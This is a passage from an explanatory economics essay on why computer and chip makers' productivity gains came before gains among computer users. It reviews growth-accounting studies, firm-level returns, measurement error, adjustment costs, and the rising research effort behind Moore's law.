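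Computers and chips supplied about half of MFP growth in all three periods, even though their contribution tripled, from 0.20 to 0.63 percentage points. If both industries had kept their 1974–90 rates of MFP growth but reached their 1996–99 weights, they would have contributed about 0.43 points. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from their larger share of the economy, and the rest came from faster progress. Chips became far cheaper, but buyers spent so much more on them that their weight tripled. A sector that keeps improving at the same pace can thus contribute more to aggregate growth because its sales grow faster than the economy.

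### A broader sector and the 1970s

In Issues in Science and Technology, Stiroh and McGuckin report that MFP in the computer-producing sector grew by 2.2% a year between 1979 and 1991, about a fifth of Oliner and Sichel's rate for computers.

Most of the difference probably comes from how broadly the sector is defined. Its output grew only 2.3% a year in 1979–91, while business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, grew 34% a year in the first half of the 1980s and 13% in the second half. A sector made up mainly of computer makers could hardly have grown so slowly, so this one must have included a lot of other machinery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, places computers within "industrial and commercial machinery". If computers were a fifth of such a sector and their MFP grew 11.6% a year while MFP in the rest did not grow, the sector's MFP would grow 2.3% a year.

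The two accounts are much closer on how much the producers contributed to aggregate MFP growth. Stiroh and McGuckin attribute up to a third of that growth in the 1980s to their sector. Aggregate MFP grew 0.3% a year, so the sector contributed up to about 0.1 percentage points, close to Oliner and Sichel's 0.12 for computers without chips. A broader definition of the sector lowers its MFP growth rate but raises its weight in the economy, so its contribution, which is the product of the two, changes much less. Stiroh and McGuckin also find that the sector's share fell to about 20% in 1991–94, because other manufacturers had begun to improve faster.

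They differ more seriously on the 1970s. Stiroh and McGuckin find that MFP in the computer-producing sector fell between 1973 and 1979. Taken at face value, this would mean that the producers had no boom in the early years of the paradox.

The official quality-adjusted price of computers fell at least as fast in the 1970s as in the 1980s. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) reports annual declines of 18.6% in 1970–75, 15.0% in 1975–80, 14.7% in 1980–85 and 11.0% in 1985–90. The 1970s decline was even faster relative to other prices, which rose more quickly in that decade.

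A fall in the broad sector's MFP is compatible with a boom in computer making. Suppose computers were a tenth of the sector in the 1970s and improved 11.6% a year. They would add about 1.2 points a year to the sector's MFP growth, but if MFP in the other nine tenths fell by 1.4% a year, the sector's overall MFP would still decline slightly. These shares are invented, and nobody can tell from the sector's total what happened inside it.

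Claims about the 1970s therefore need more care than claims about the 1980s. Oliner and Sichel give a single average for 1974–90, which doesn't show how MFP changed within those years. The evidence for rapid progress in the 1970s consists mostly of prices, while from 1979 both sets of accounts show the producers improving much faster than the rest of the economy. An economist in 1980 couldn't have found the boom in official industry figures either, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis treated computer prices as constant until 1985. A boom can be missing from industry data as well as from national totals if statisticians define the industry too broadly or lack a price for what it makes.

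### Why using computers added little before 1995

Computers affect growth through their makers' own productivity and through capital deepening in the businesses that buy them. Solow was writing about the second effect, and Oliner and Sichel wrote their 1994 paper in response to him.

They answer that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to make much difference to growth. At the end of 1993, computers and peripheral equipment made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and structures, after depreciation.

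An input's contribution to output growth is its share of total income multiplied by its growth rate. Nobody observes the income a company earns from its computers, so Oliner and Sichel estimate it. They assume that a computer earns the same net return as any other investment, an average of 12.3% a year. But a computer loses about 24.3% of its value each year as better machines appear, and the owner has to earn that back. Each dollar of computers must therefore bring in 36.6 cents a year, compared with 15.4 cents for other equipment and structures.

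Even at that high rate, computers earned only 0.6% of business income between 1970 and 1992. The quality-adjusted stock of computers grew 27.6% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to output growth of about 0.17 points a year, and the year-by-year calculation gives 0.16. Output grew 2.77% a year, of which all other capital contributed 1.00 point.

The contribution is even smaller after subtracting depreciation from output. Oliner and Sichel imagine a machine that produces $6 trillion of goods a year but wears out within the year and costs $6 trillion to replace. It would have doubled measured output at the time without making anyone better off. Much of what computers produced also went into replacing them, and they added only 0.06 percentage points a year to the growth of net output.

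A critic could object that the calculation assumes what it should prove, since it gives computers the same net return as any other capital. Oliner and Sichel therefore repeat it with more favourable assumptions:

- Paul Romer had suggested that investment spreads knowledge to other firms. Taking the most extreme version of his estimates raises the contribution for 1970–92 to 0.32 points a year.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that large firms earned a gross return of 81% on computers. At that rate, computers contributed 0.35 points a year in 1987–91.
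- Alan Krueger had found that people who used computers at work earned 10% to 15% more. If the whole premium reflected higher productivity, the spread of computers added 0.38 points a year in 1984–89.

These are all larger than the original estimate for 1970–92, but far smaller than the slowdown of about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s. Including software and the staff who run the computers would roughly double the original estimate, but it would still be small.

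This convincingly explains why computers didn't end the slowdown, but not why the slowdown happened, as Oliner and Sichel acknowledge. It also doesn't show whether firms were using their computers well. We would expect a small input to make a small contribution even if every machine paid for itself, so that question has to be answered with studies of individual firms rather than aggregate figures.

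The paper's forecast was less successful. Oliner and Sichel expected computers to remain a small share of capital, and concluded that even rapidly rising purchases of hardware and software would probably not produce a large pickup in growth, but one had begun within two years.

### The speed-up after 1995

Labour productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel divided this speed-up among its sources in 2000, 2002 and 2007, the last time with Kevin Stiroh. Here information technology (IT) means computers, software and communications equipment.

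| Source of the speed-up, in percentage points | 2000 paper | 2002 paper | 2007 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| MFP in computers and semiconductors | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| MFP in all other industries | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| **Total speed-up in labour productivity** | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

The columns cover different years. The 2000 paper compares 1991–95 with 1996–99, the 2002 paper extends the later period to 2001, and *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) compares 1973–95 with 1995–2000. "Everything else" covers other capital and the skills of the workforce. In the 2007 paper, it also includes changes in how intensively firms used workers and machines.

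Computer producers' own progress accounts for 0.35 to 0.43 points, or about 40% of the speed-up. The larger part came from other businesses, which bought far more IT than before. Computers alone added about a quarter of a point a year to output growth before 1995 and 0.62 points a year in 1996–99. Their share of business income rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the computer stock's growth rate doubled from 17.5% to 36.0% a year.

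The estimates for MFP in other industries vary most. The drop to 0.07 points in the 2002 paper comes mainly from including 2001, a recession year when businesses had idle workers and machines. Oliner and Sichel therefore warn against concluding that the gains outside IT had disappeared. They had already examined online commerce as a possible source of such gains and found that it contributed little. Using generous estimates of its volume in 1999 and assuming it saved 10% of costs, they calculated savings of about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, this comes to less than 0.1 points a year.

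Researchers also disagree much more about the benefits of using computers than about the gains in making them. For the late 1990s, Karl Whelan put the contribution of computer use to output growth at 0.82 points a year, while Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh put it at 0.36. Michael Kiley got −0.27 for 1985–98 because he assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work. In his model, the disruption from rapid investment outweighed everything the existing machines produced. Oliner and Sichel think this effect is exaggerated, partly because old computer systems also need a lot of support.

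### Gordon's dispute

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that the lasting part of the speed-up had taken place entirely within computer manufacturing. He estimated this part at 0.3 percentage points of trend growth in labour productivity, after removing what he attributed to the business cycle and to changes in how statisticians measured prices. If he was right, the enormous investment in computers by everyone else had contributed nothing to the acceleration in the trend.

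Oliner and Sichel reproduce his calculation with updated figures that he gave them. Labour productivity in computer manufacturing grew 25.1% a year in 1972–95, when computers made up 0.9% of business output. From the end of 1995 it grew 35.1% a year, with a share of 1.5%:

0.015 × 35.1% − 0.009 × 25.1% = 0.53% − 0.23% = 0.30%

This is close to their own estimate of 0.26 points for computer makers and the chips that go into computers. The second term of the calculation also implies that computer makers added about 0.23 points a year to labour productivity growth during the paradox years, 1972 to 1995, in line with what Oliner and Sichel found by a different method.

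The dispute was over the size of the total gain. After the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon estimated that the trend had risen by about 0.5 percentage points, which left 0.2 points for the rest of the economy. His original claim that computer manufacturing explained the whole gain no longer held.

But he still attributed much of the speed-up to the business cycle. Oliner and Sichel broke down actual growth without trying to separate the cycle from the trend, so part of the gain they attributed to IT may have been temporary. With only four years of data, neither side could be sure how large that part was.

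Under Gordon's original claim, the productivity boom would have been confined even more completely to computer producers, this time in years when aggregate productivity growth was accelerating. His revision weakens that claim, but his estimate of computer producers' contribution to growth is still close to Oliner and Sichel's.

### Jorgenson's accounts

Jorgenson used a wider definition of the economy that includes the services people get from their own homes, cars and household computers, so business computers are a smaller part of the total. His conclusions are still similar to those in Oliner and Sichel's 2000 paper. He finds that the industries producing IT generated less than 5% of gross domestic income but accounted for nearly half of the surge in productivity growth after 1995. Oliner and Sichel attribute a little over half of the rise in MFP growth, 0.37 of 0.68 percentage points,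 to computers and chips.

He also finds that faster growth in capital raised output growth by close to a percentage point after 1995, and that IT accounted for more than half of this. In 2002, computers, software and communications equipment still made up only 3.8% of the country's tangible capital, which in his accounts includes land and housing. But the services of IT capital grew 18.3% a year in 1995–2002, up from 12.6% in 1989–95, which was fast enough that IT's contribution was no longer negligible despite its small share.

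Jorgenson argued that the acceleration might not last, because it came from the chip industry's move to a two-year product cycle. If the industry returned to a slower cycle, the additional growth from chips would end even though chips kept improving.

### The end of the speed-up

The producers' contribution passed its peak around 2000, as the 2007 accounts show:

| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
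|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth per year | 1.47% | 2.51% | 2.86% |
| **Contribution in percentage points** | | | |
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| MFP in computers and semiconductors | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| MFP in software and communications equipment | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| MFP in all other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

After 2000, the contribution of computers and chips fell by about half, and businesses cut IT investment after technology shares collapsed, yet labour productivity grew faster than before. During the paradox, computer producers had boomed while aggregate productivity grew slowly. Anyone who had used aggregate productivity to judge progress in computing would have been wrong in both periods.

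MFP growth in other industries more than made up the difference. Oliner and colleagues find signs that part of this growth came from cost-cutting. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards. Gains from cost-cutting can't be repeated indefinitely. Firms may also have been learning to use the equipment they had bought in the 1990s.

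The order of events also depends on what counts as investment. Official statistics at the time left out most spending on intangible assets, such as new ways of organising a business. Oliner and colleagues add an estimate of the intangible investment that goes with IT and find that labour productivity growth fell from 2.95% a year in 1995–2000 to 2.43% in 2000–06, so on this measure the economy slowed at the same time as the computer producers.

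The economists' expectations also fell slightly. In 2002, Oliner and Sichel thought labour productivity would probably grow 2% to 2¾% a year over the following decade, and that much or perhaps all of the speed-up could last. By 2007, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh had a central estimate of 2¼%, with a plausible range of 1¼% to 3¼%, and noted that growth had recently slowed considerably. Economists now usually date the end of the speed-up to about 2004.

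It is harder to say how far progress in chip making itself slowed in those later years, because the official index of microprocessor prices missed most of the price decline between 2008 and 2013. Growth accounts that rely on that index would show chip makers improving much more slowly than they did.

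## Studies of computer users: why gains elsewhere were small and late

Businesses that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly substituted them for workers and other equipment. In some industries this raised labour productivity, but it did little for multifactor productivity (MFP) during most of the productivity paradox. Oliner and Sichel found that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to change the national figures much. That leaves open whether buyers got their money's worth, which economists have tried to find out by comparing industries and companies that bought many computers with others that bought few.

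### Heavy and light users

In Issues in Science and Technology, Stiroh and McGuckin divide the private economy into 34 sectors and call a sector computer-using if computers made up more than 4% of its capital input in 1991. Only eight sectors qualify. Five are in manufacturing, and the other three are trade, finance (with insurance and real estate), and a mixed group that includes software, health care and law. These three service sectors accounted for more than three quarters of all computer input. In manufacturing, a quarter of the plants that the Census Bureau surveyed in 1993 used none of the 17 advanced technologies on its list, such as computer-aided design.

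Computer input grew by more than 17% a year between 1973 and 1991 in all eight sectors. Hours worked fell in three of them and grew faster than 3% a year in only two. Stiroh and McGuckin conclude that businesses responded to falling prices by replacing expensive inputs with cheap ones.

Substitution of this kind raises labour productivity but not MFP. If an insurer replaces half its clerks with computers that cost as much as those clerks did, and processes the same number of claims, output per hour of clerical work doubles but MFP stays the same.

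Labour productivity in manufacturing fits this account. From 1960 to 1973 it grew 2.8% a year in the five sectors that later used computers heavily and 3.1% in the other 16. Growth slowed to about 1.5% in both groups in 1973–79. In 1990–96 it was 5.7% in the heavy users and 2.6% in the others.

Some of that lead may come from the computer makers. The 21 sectors cover all of manufacturing, so one of them must include the computer makers, which Stiroh and McGuckin describe as important users of their own product. If that sector is among the five, the comparison overstates what computers did for other manufacturers.

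Services showed no such difference. In 1990–96, labour productivity outside manufacturing grew 0.9% a year in the computer-using sectors and 0.8% in the rest, although the three service sectors owned most of the computers.

Stiroh and McGuckin find no relationship between MFP and the growth of computer use, either across all 34 sectors or among the eight heavy users. They don't regard this as a failure, because substituting computers for other inputs would not by itself raise MFP, even if every purchase was sensible.

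### Returns in individual companies

Sector averages combine companies that used computers well with companies that used them badly. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, therefore followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the companies earned about a normal return on their computers. Over five to seven years, the computers' contribution to productivity and output was up to five times greater.

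In a draft of the same paper, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) explain in detail how they analysed 599 companies. They took their computer data from a survey firm that tracked individual machines at about 25,000 sites. For each company, they calculated MFP growth without counting computers as an input, then tested whether this growth was higher in companies whose computing capital had grown faster. The result is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when a company has 1% more computing capital.

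Computers cost the average company about 1% of the value it added, so at an elasticity of 0.01 they just paid for themselves. A company with $1 billion of value added, the average in the sample, would spend about $10 million a year on computers, and 10% more computing would cost it another $1 million. That would raise output by $1 million at an elasticity of 0.01 and by $2.8 million at 0.028. Only the excess over cost counts as MFP growth, which is zero in the first case and $1.8 million in the second.

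| Years over which growth is measured | Elasticity, basic estimate | Elasticity, with instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.036 |

In the basic estimates, the benefit of computers rises from about equal to their cost over one year to nearly three times their cost over seven. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think companies needed years to reorganise around their computers, so short comparisons miss most of the benefit. They ran the same test on research and development spending, and its estimated effect did not grow with the length of the comparison.

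The evidence for high returns is better than the evidence for a delay. The three-year estimate is almost zero, which doesn't fit a steady rise. The seven-year estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to nearly 0.06. The last column of the table uses only the part of computer growth that outside factors predict, such as energy prices and the type of system a company already had. This guards against bias from companies buying computers because business was good. These estimates are mostly higher, but they show no clear trend after the third year.

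Random errors in the survey could also make the gains look delayed. Miscounting a company's computers distorts a comparison over one year, when the company's computing has changed little, more than a comparison over seven years of growth. Short comparisons would then understate the return even if it never changed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt point out that in this case the true return would be at least as high as the long-run estimate. The return would still be high, but the gains would have arrived without delay and been hard to detect in the short comparisons.

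Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that, despite high returns, computers added only 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to output growth in these companies while computing capital grew about 25% a year. They can't say whether the whole economy gained as much. Its gain could be smaller if companies used computers to take sales from competitors, or larger if customers and imitators also benefited. The sample also leaves out most banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users.

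### Output that statisticians missed

Official statistics may have missed some of computers' effects on services. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated banks' output growth from their employment growth, which, as Stiroh and McGuckin note, made measured labour productivity constant by definition. If cash machines let banks serve more customers with fewer tellers, measured output would fall along with the number of tellers.

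Improvements can fail to show up even in a company's own totals. Erwin Diewert and Ann Marie Smith studied a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its inventory and then reorganised how it handled stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that the wholesaler's MFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. It held much less stock of each product, but its total inventory barely changed because it now carried many more products.

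McGuckin and Stiroh (2000), in *Do Computers Make Output Harder to Measure?*, try to estimate the size of this measurement error. They take the productivity gain of heavy computer users in manufacturing, assume that computers did as much for heavy users elsewhere, and attribute the shortfall to measurement error. For 13 computer-intensive industries outside manufacturing, they estimate that the error grew by 0.74 to 1.57 percentage points a year in the 1990s. These industries produced less than a seventh of GDP, so the error lowered measured aggregate productivity growth by 0.10 to 0.20 points. The growing share of the economy in hard-to-measure industries lowered it by another 0.22 to 0.30 points.

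These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that computers were equally useful in both parts of the economy. If computers were less useful to a law firm than to a factory, some of the shortfall was real. The calculation indicates how large the error could be without proving that the missing output existed.

Measurement error must also have grown after 1973 to explain the slowdown, because an error that was equally large before and after lowers measured growth in both periods. The economic historian Paul David tests this in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Industries whose output is hard to measure grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to about 60% in 1969–90. This shift lowers aggregate labour productivity growth by only 0.13 percentage points, less than 12% of the slowdown.

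David considers it more likely that new products made the error worse. Statisticians usually add a product to a price index only after it has won a substantial share of its market, by which time its steepest price declines are over. He estimates that new products rose from 9% to 46% of an average supermarket's stock between 1975 and 1992, assuming stores carried half of the new products that appeared. Triplett disputed the argument, partly because the number of new products in supermarkets had grown faster before 1972 than after. David replied that what matters is how quickly new products replace old ones. The growth of the error and computers' part in it remain uncertain.

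### Reorganisation and the cost of adjustment

A company that installs computers also has to train staff, write software and change how people work. National accounts at the time recorded little of this as investment, though it took labour and was meant to produce gains later. An economist who compares the eventual gain with the price of the hardware alone will therefore overestimate the return on computers.

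Brynjolfsson and Hitt find that a dollar of computing input returned about $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run, after correcting for computers and computer staff that their data had misclassified as other inputs. For unrecorded spending to bring the long-run return down to a dollar, companies would have needed to spend a further $6.50 for every dollar of measured computer input. One industry study put the lifetime cost of software, staff and operation at up to five times the cost of the hardware. Brynjolfsson and Hitt find it implausible that software and other technical items made up the full $6.50, and infer that reorganisation accounts for much of the rest, though they don't measure it directly in this study.

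Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang found that between 1986 and 1994 stock market investors valued a dollar of a company's computers at $5 to $20, presumably because the computers came with trained staff and better procedures that did not appear on the balance sheet. The $20 figure comes from comparing different companies, and the $5 figure from following the same companies over time. The gap suggests that successful companies tended to own more computers for reasons unrelated to the computers' effects.

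*Computers and Growth with Costs of Adjustment* (Kiley 1999) includes these costs in a growth account. Suppose an office of 100 people produces $10 million of work a year. It buys computers, and five people spend the year setting them up and training the others, so the office produces only $9.5 million. Measured MFP falls by at least 5%. If five people do the same the next year, output stays at $9.5 million and growth is zero. When they return to their old jobs, output recovers even before anyone has gained from the computers. Adjustment costs therefore lower growth only while they are rising, and raise it when they fall.

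In Kiley's model the cost depends on how fast a business adds to its computers:

Adjustment cost = ½ × c × (I/K − x)² × K

Here K is the existing stock of computers, I is new investment, x is the rate of investment that causes no disruption, and c sets how expensive the disruption is. He also adjusts the result for the falling price of computers. Because the formula squares the excess of the investment rate over x, doubling that excess quadruples the cost, so a new technology that businesses buy in a rush is far more disruptive than a familiar one.

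Kiley finds that, without adjustment costs, computers added 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth in 1974–84 and 0.23 in 1985–98, close to other estimates. With adjustment costs, the contribution is negative in both periods, at −0.26 to −0.36 points in the first and −0.14 to −0.29 in the second, depending on the values of c and x. On these estimates, underlying MFP growth since 1974 was about half a point higher than official figures show, which accounts for more than a quarter of the slowdown. Businesses in Kiley's model accept the disruption because they expect later gains to make up for it, so he does not conclude that they were wrong to buy computers.

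Kiley's result depends on what counts as adjustment. He relies on a survey by the consulting firm Gartner, in which hardware made up only 20% to 40% of spending on information technology. He treats the rest, which went to training, support and software, as the cost of adjusting to new machines. Oliner and Sichel's objection that old systems also need support is therefore serious. An office that pays the same support bill every year is not adjusting to new machines, and a smaller adjustment cost would shrink the negative contribution.

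The timing also fits the model poorly. Investment in personal computers grew 34% a year in 1990–94 and 46% in 1995–98, and annual purchases rose from 60% of the existing stock to 85%. This should have increased the disruption, but productivity growth accelerated. Other gains may have outweighed the disruption. Kiley's forecast of long-run labour productivity growth, about 1.8% a year, was closer than the 1% implied by the standard method, but actual growth was over 2.5% in both 1995–2000 and 2000–06.

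### The comparison with electricity

David had argued since 1989 that computers would raise productivity only after a long transition, as electricity had. American businesses began using dynamos, which generate electricity, in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, but factories did not reach the final stages of electrification until the second quarter of the twentieth. David argues that to benefit fully from a technology with so many uses, an economy needs new buildings and equipment, new skills, new forms of organisation and sometimes new laws. During the transition, some companies waste money on approaches that fail, and older equipment loses value.

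David made this argument several years before productivity growth recovered, which counts in its favour. However, his argument included no date for the recovery or estimate of its size. He wrote that the gains were not guaranteed and that the transition normally takes decades, so a recovery in 1985 or 2015 would have fit his argument about as well as the one that began in 1995. The studies of companies provide more specific evidence for the same mechanism.

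The electricity comparison is about factories, which used the technology. It would be a second example of productivity growing in a producing sector before it grew among customers only if power companies or makers of electrical equipment had rapid MFP growth in the decades before factories gained. The factories' slow adoption doesn't show that, because buyers may be slow to adopt a technology whether or not its makers are improving quickly.

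David also points to an earlier period in which rapid innovation coincided with slow MFP growth. Between the 1830s and the 1880s, most of the growth in American labour productivity came from more capital, as new machinery replaced craft skills and animal power. Stiroh and McGuckin found a similar pattern for computers. The earlier period suggests that a major technology can spread for half a century mainly through investment, with little visible effect on MFP.

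### Whether later gains were overstated

Many economists in this debate suspected that official figures missed some of the benefits of computers. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, finds the opposite error in more recent data. He studies the use of computer and electronic components in 59 American industries from 1997 to 2021. These components are parts that go into other products, such as the electronics in a car.

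Young's test relies on the fact that a real productivity gain lowers an industry's costs, which affects its price and how much its customers buy. If statisticians overstate a product's improvement in quality, they record too large a fall in price and too much growth in output and productivity. These three figures then no longer relate to each other as they do in other industries. Young finds such a mismatch, and it is larger in industries where computer and electronic components make up a larger share of costs.

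Young then checks the result with a different method. As with chips and computers, crediting a maker of aircraft parts with too much output makes the MFP of the aircraft manufacturer that buys the parts look too low. He finds that MFP growth is higher in industries that use many computer components and lower in industries whose suppliers use many. Overstated output would explain both findings, while a real benefit from computers would be unlikely to make the suppliers' customers less productive. The statistical evidence is weaker for the effect on customers than for the effect on users.

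The estimated error is about 0.3 percentage points of annual growth for each percentage point of costs spent on these components. Correcting for it lowers carmakers' output growth from 1.5% a year to 0.5%. Across the private sector, the correction lowers annual GDP growth of 2.3% by 0.3 points and removes about half of MFP growth. Industries that use more computer components then show no additional MFP growth.

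This would make the late gains among computer users smaller. Growth accounts attribute 1.17 points a year of MFP growth in 2000–06 to industries outside information technology, and most of that would remain even if the whole 0.3-point correction fell on them. Young's result also provides little evidence about office computers, because they count as equipment rather than components and his estimates for equipment are inconclusive.

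The largest correction is to computer and electronics makers, whose output growth of 4.1% a year becomes a decline of about 1%. Young acknowledges that this seems large, but cites two Bureau of Economic Analysis researchers who found that price indexes overstated the decline in desktop and notebook prices by 6 and 8 percentage points a year, respectively, in 2011–20. One possible reason is that buyers pay less for an ageing model partly because it will become obsolete sooner, and this discount can appear in an index as a fall in the price of performance.

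Young's estimates use no data from the paradox years. If an error of 5 points a year had already existed then, the producers' boom would have been smaller but would not have disappeared. Chip prices fell far faster than that, and Nordhaus found very rapid progress without using hedonic indexes.

The direction of the error in Young's period is also unsettled for some products. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that official figures understated the fall in microprocessor prices after 2008. This would make chip buyers look too productive, which could account for some of what Young finds. It would not explain why the buyers' own customers look less productive.

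### How long the producers led

Computer and chip makers' gains in multifactor productivity (MFP) came about two decades before the rest of the economy's, if prices are a fair guide to their progress in the 1970s. Their lead in labour productivity was shorter, since manufacturers that used computers heavily were already well ahead of other manufacturers in 1990–96.

Individual companies may have needed much less time than the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and Hitt find large returns within five to seven years, although they had only eight years of data and could not have detected a longer delay. At that pace, a company that bought computers in 1975 would have had most of the benefit by about 1982. The economy took longer partly because early purchases were small.

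The speed of the boom may have added to the delay. A stock of computing capital that grows 25% a year doubles in about three years, so at least half of the country's computing capacity was always less than about three years old. If companies needed five years or more to make good use of new equipment, most of their equipment was always too new to have produced its full benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stock grew even faster in the late 1990s, when productivity was accelerating.

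Computer producers' lead in productivity was a poor guide to how much users would gain. All companies could buy the same machines at the same falling prices, but some benefited much more than others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt find that differences among companies mattered more than differences among industries. The producers' progress helps explain how much computing power businesses bought, but the return also depended on how businesses used it. Sectors that bought computers faster did not tend to have faster MFP growth.

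## Research effort and design tools: what kept chip progress going

Chip makers kept up their pace by doing more and more research. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start.

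Growth accounts measure how fast chip makers' multifactor productivity (MFP) grew, but not how much research the improvements took. A boom can continue, or even speed up, with a fixed number of researchers if better computers make the next improvement easier to find, but a boom that needs ever more researchers lasts only as long as someone pays for them.

### Counting the researchers

Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, described the pattern in 1965 from data on memory chips. Jorgenson traces it through Intel's processors, from the first in 1971, with 2,300 transistors, to the Pentium 4 in 2000, with 42 million. The count grew 34% a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 40% in ordinary terms. Bloom and colleagues treat the rate as constant, with the count doubling exactly every two years, or growing 35% a year on the logarithmic scale.

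They measure research effort by adding up the research and development spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. For companies such as IBM and Toshiba, which also make many other products, they use patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divide the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, so a company that spends $10 million on research when that average is $20,000 counts as 500 "effective researchers". As the OECD points out, this is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

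Growth then splits into two parts:

Growth rate = research productivity × research effort

With effort in 1971 set to 1, the figures are:

1971: 35% = 35% × 1

2014: 35% ≈ 1.94% × 18

A unit of research effort in 2014 thus produced one eighteenth as much growth as in 1971. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the larger effort would have raised growth to 630% a year on the logarithmic scale, which means transistor counts would have multiplied more than 500-fold each year.

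The same figures look less dramatic per doubling. Each of the 21 or 22 doublings in the period took about 14% more research than the one before. At the average rate, research effort would have grown a little more than fourfold during the productivity paradox, from 1973 to 1995.

The size of the increase depends on whose research counts:

| Research spending included | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 |
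|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Every company's spending, scaled by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialised firms | 11-fold |
| All research by chip companies, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialised firms | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, scaled by its share of patents in semiconductors | 347-fold |

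The figure for Intel mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a giant. Moore co-founded it in 1968, and in 1971 it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Measuring the whole industry avoids this problem, provided the data include companies that later faded, such as Fairchild. Bloom and colleagues took care to include them, but acknowledge that missing any early research would exaggerate the increase.

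### Criticisms of the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. The data also fit a definition in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Under that definition, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because the yearly increase in transistor count was over a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

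Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit and that their research is about exponential growth. This answer is enough for the computing precedent, which concerns a percentage rate of progress. Guzey and colleagues themselves accept that the definition of an idea does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

Their other objections concern the count of researchers. They start from the estimated 8-fold increase and halve it, supposing that the industry had found twice as many uses for semiconductors, so that a smaller share of its research concerned processors. They then divide by four, supposing that the typical researcher had slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% as the best people moved into software. Finally, they halve the result again to allow for older and more bureaucratic companies, which leaves a 50% decrease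 instead of an increase.

Only the 8-fold starting point comes from data. Guzey and colleagues present the rest as a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. But they have a point about talent. Dividing by wages corrects for ability only if pay reflects it. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average male graduate earned about $20,500. If an industry lost a few people like him and hired many ordinary engineers, its research effort would seem to have grown more than it had.

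In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the world had as many researchers, adjusted for quality, working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. That is hard to believe, and the evidence for a large increase is strong, but 18-fold is only one of several reasonable estimates of its size.

Some of the fall in research productivity may also come from crowding. When two companies solve the same problem separately, they spend twice the effort on one solution. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme correction that halves the growth rate of effort, which would shrink the 18-fold increase to about fourfold. Even with that correction, ideas became harder to find, though more slowly, and the industry could not have kept up its pace with constant effort.

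Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* draws on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which measures ideas by patents. It finds that the average American company's patents per dollar of research rose 50% between 1977 and recent years, though the data are too noisy to be sure they rose at all. On this view, companies invent as well as ever, but markets have become worse at rewarding the best inventions. This may well be true of productivity growth in the whole economy, but it is less persuasive for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measure the chips themselves, which chip makers kept improving and selling at the usual rate.

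### Computers that designed chips

In the early 1970s, engineers still laid out chips on drafting tables and cut the patterns into rubylith, a red masking film. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) describes how software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), steadily automated this work over the next three decades. In its account, each step solved one problem and allowed more complicated chips, which brought new problems.

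The change was under way when Intel designed its 386 processor, introduced in 1985. Fairly late in the project, the designers decided to let software arrange parts of the chip. The software chose a position for each logic gate, a small circuit that performs an operation such as AND or OR, and then a path for each wire. According to *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024), the team placed and connected 2,254 gates, with more than 10,000 components, in seven weeks. This was faster than doing it by hand and avoided human error.

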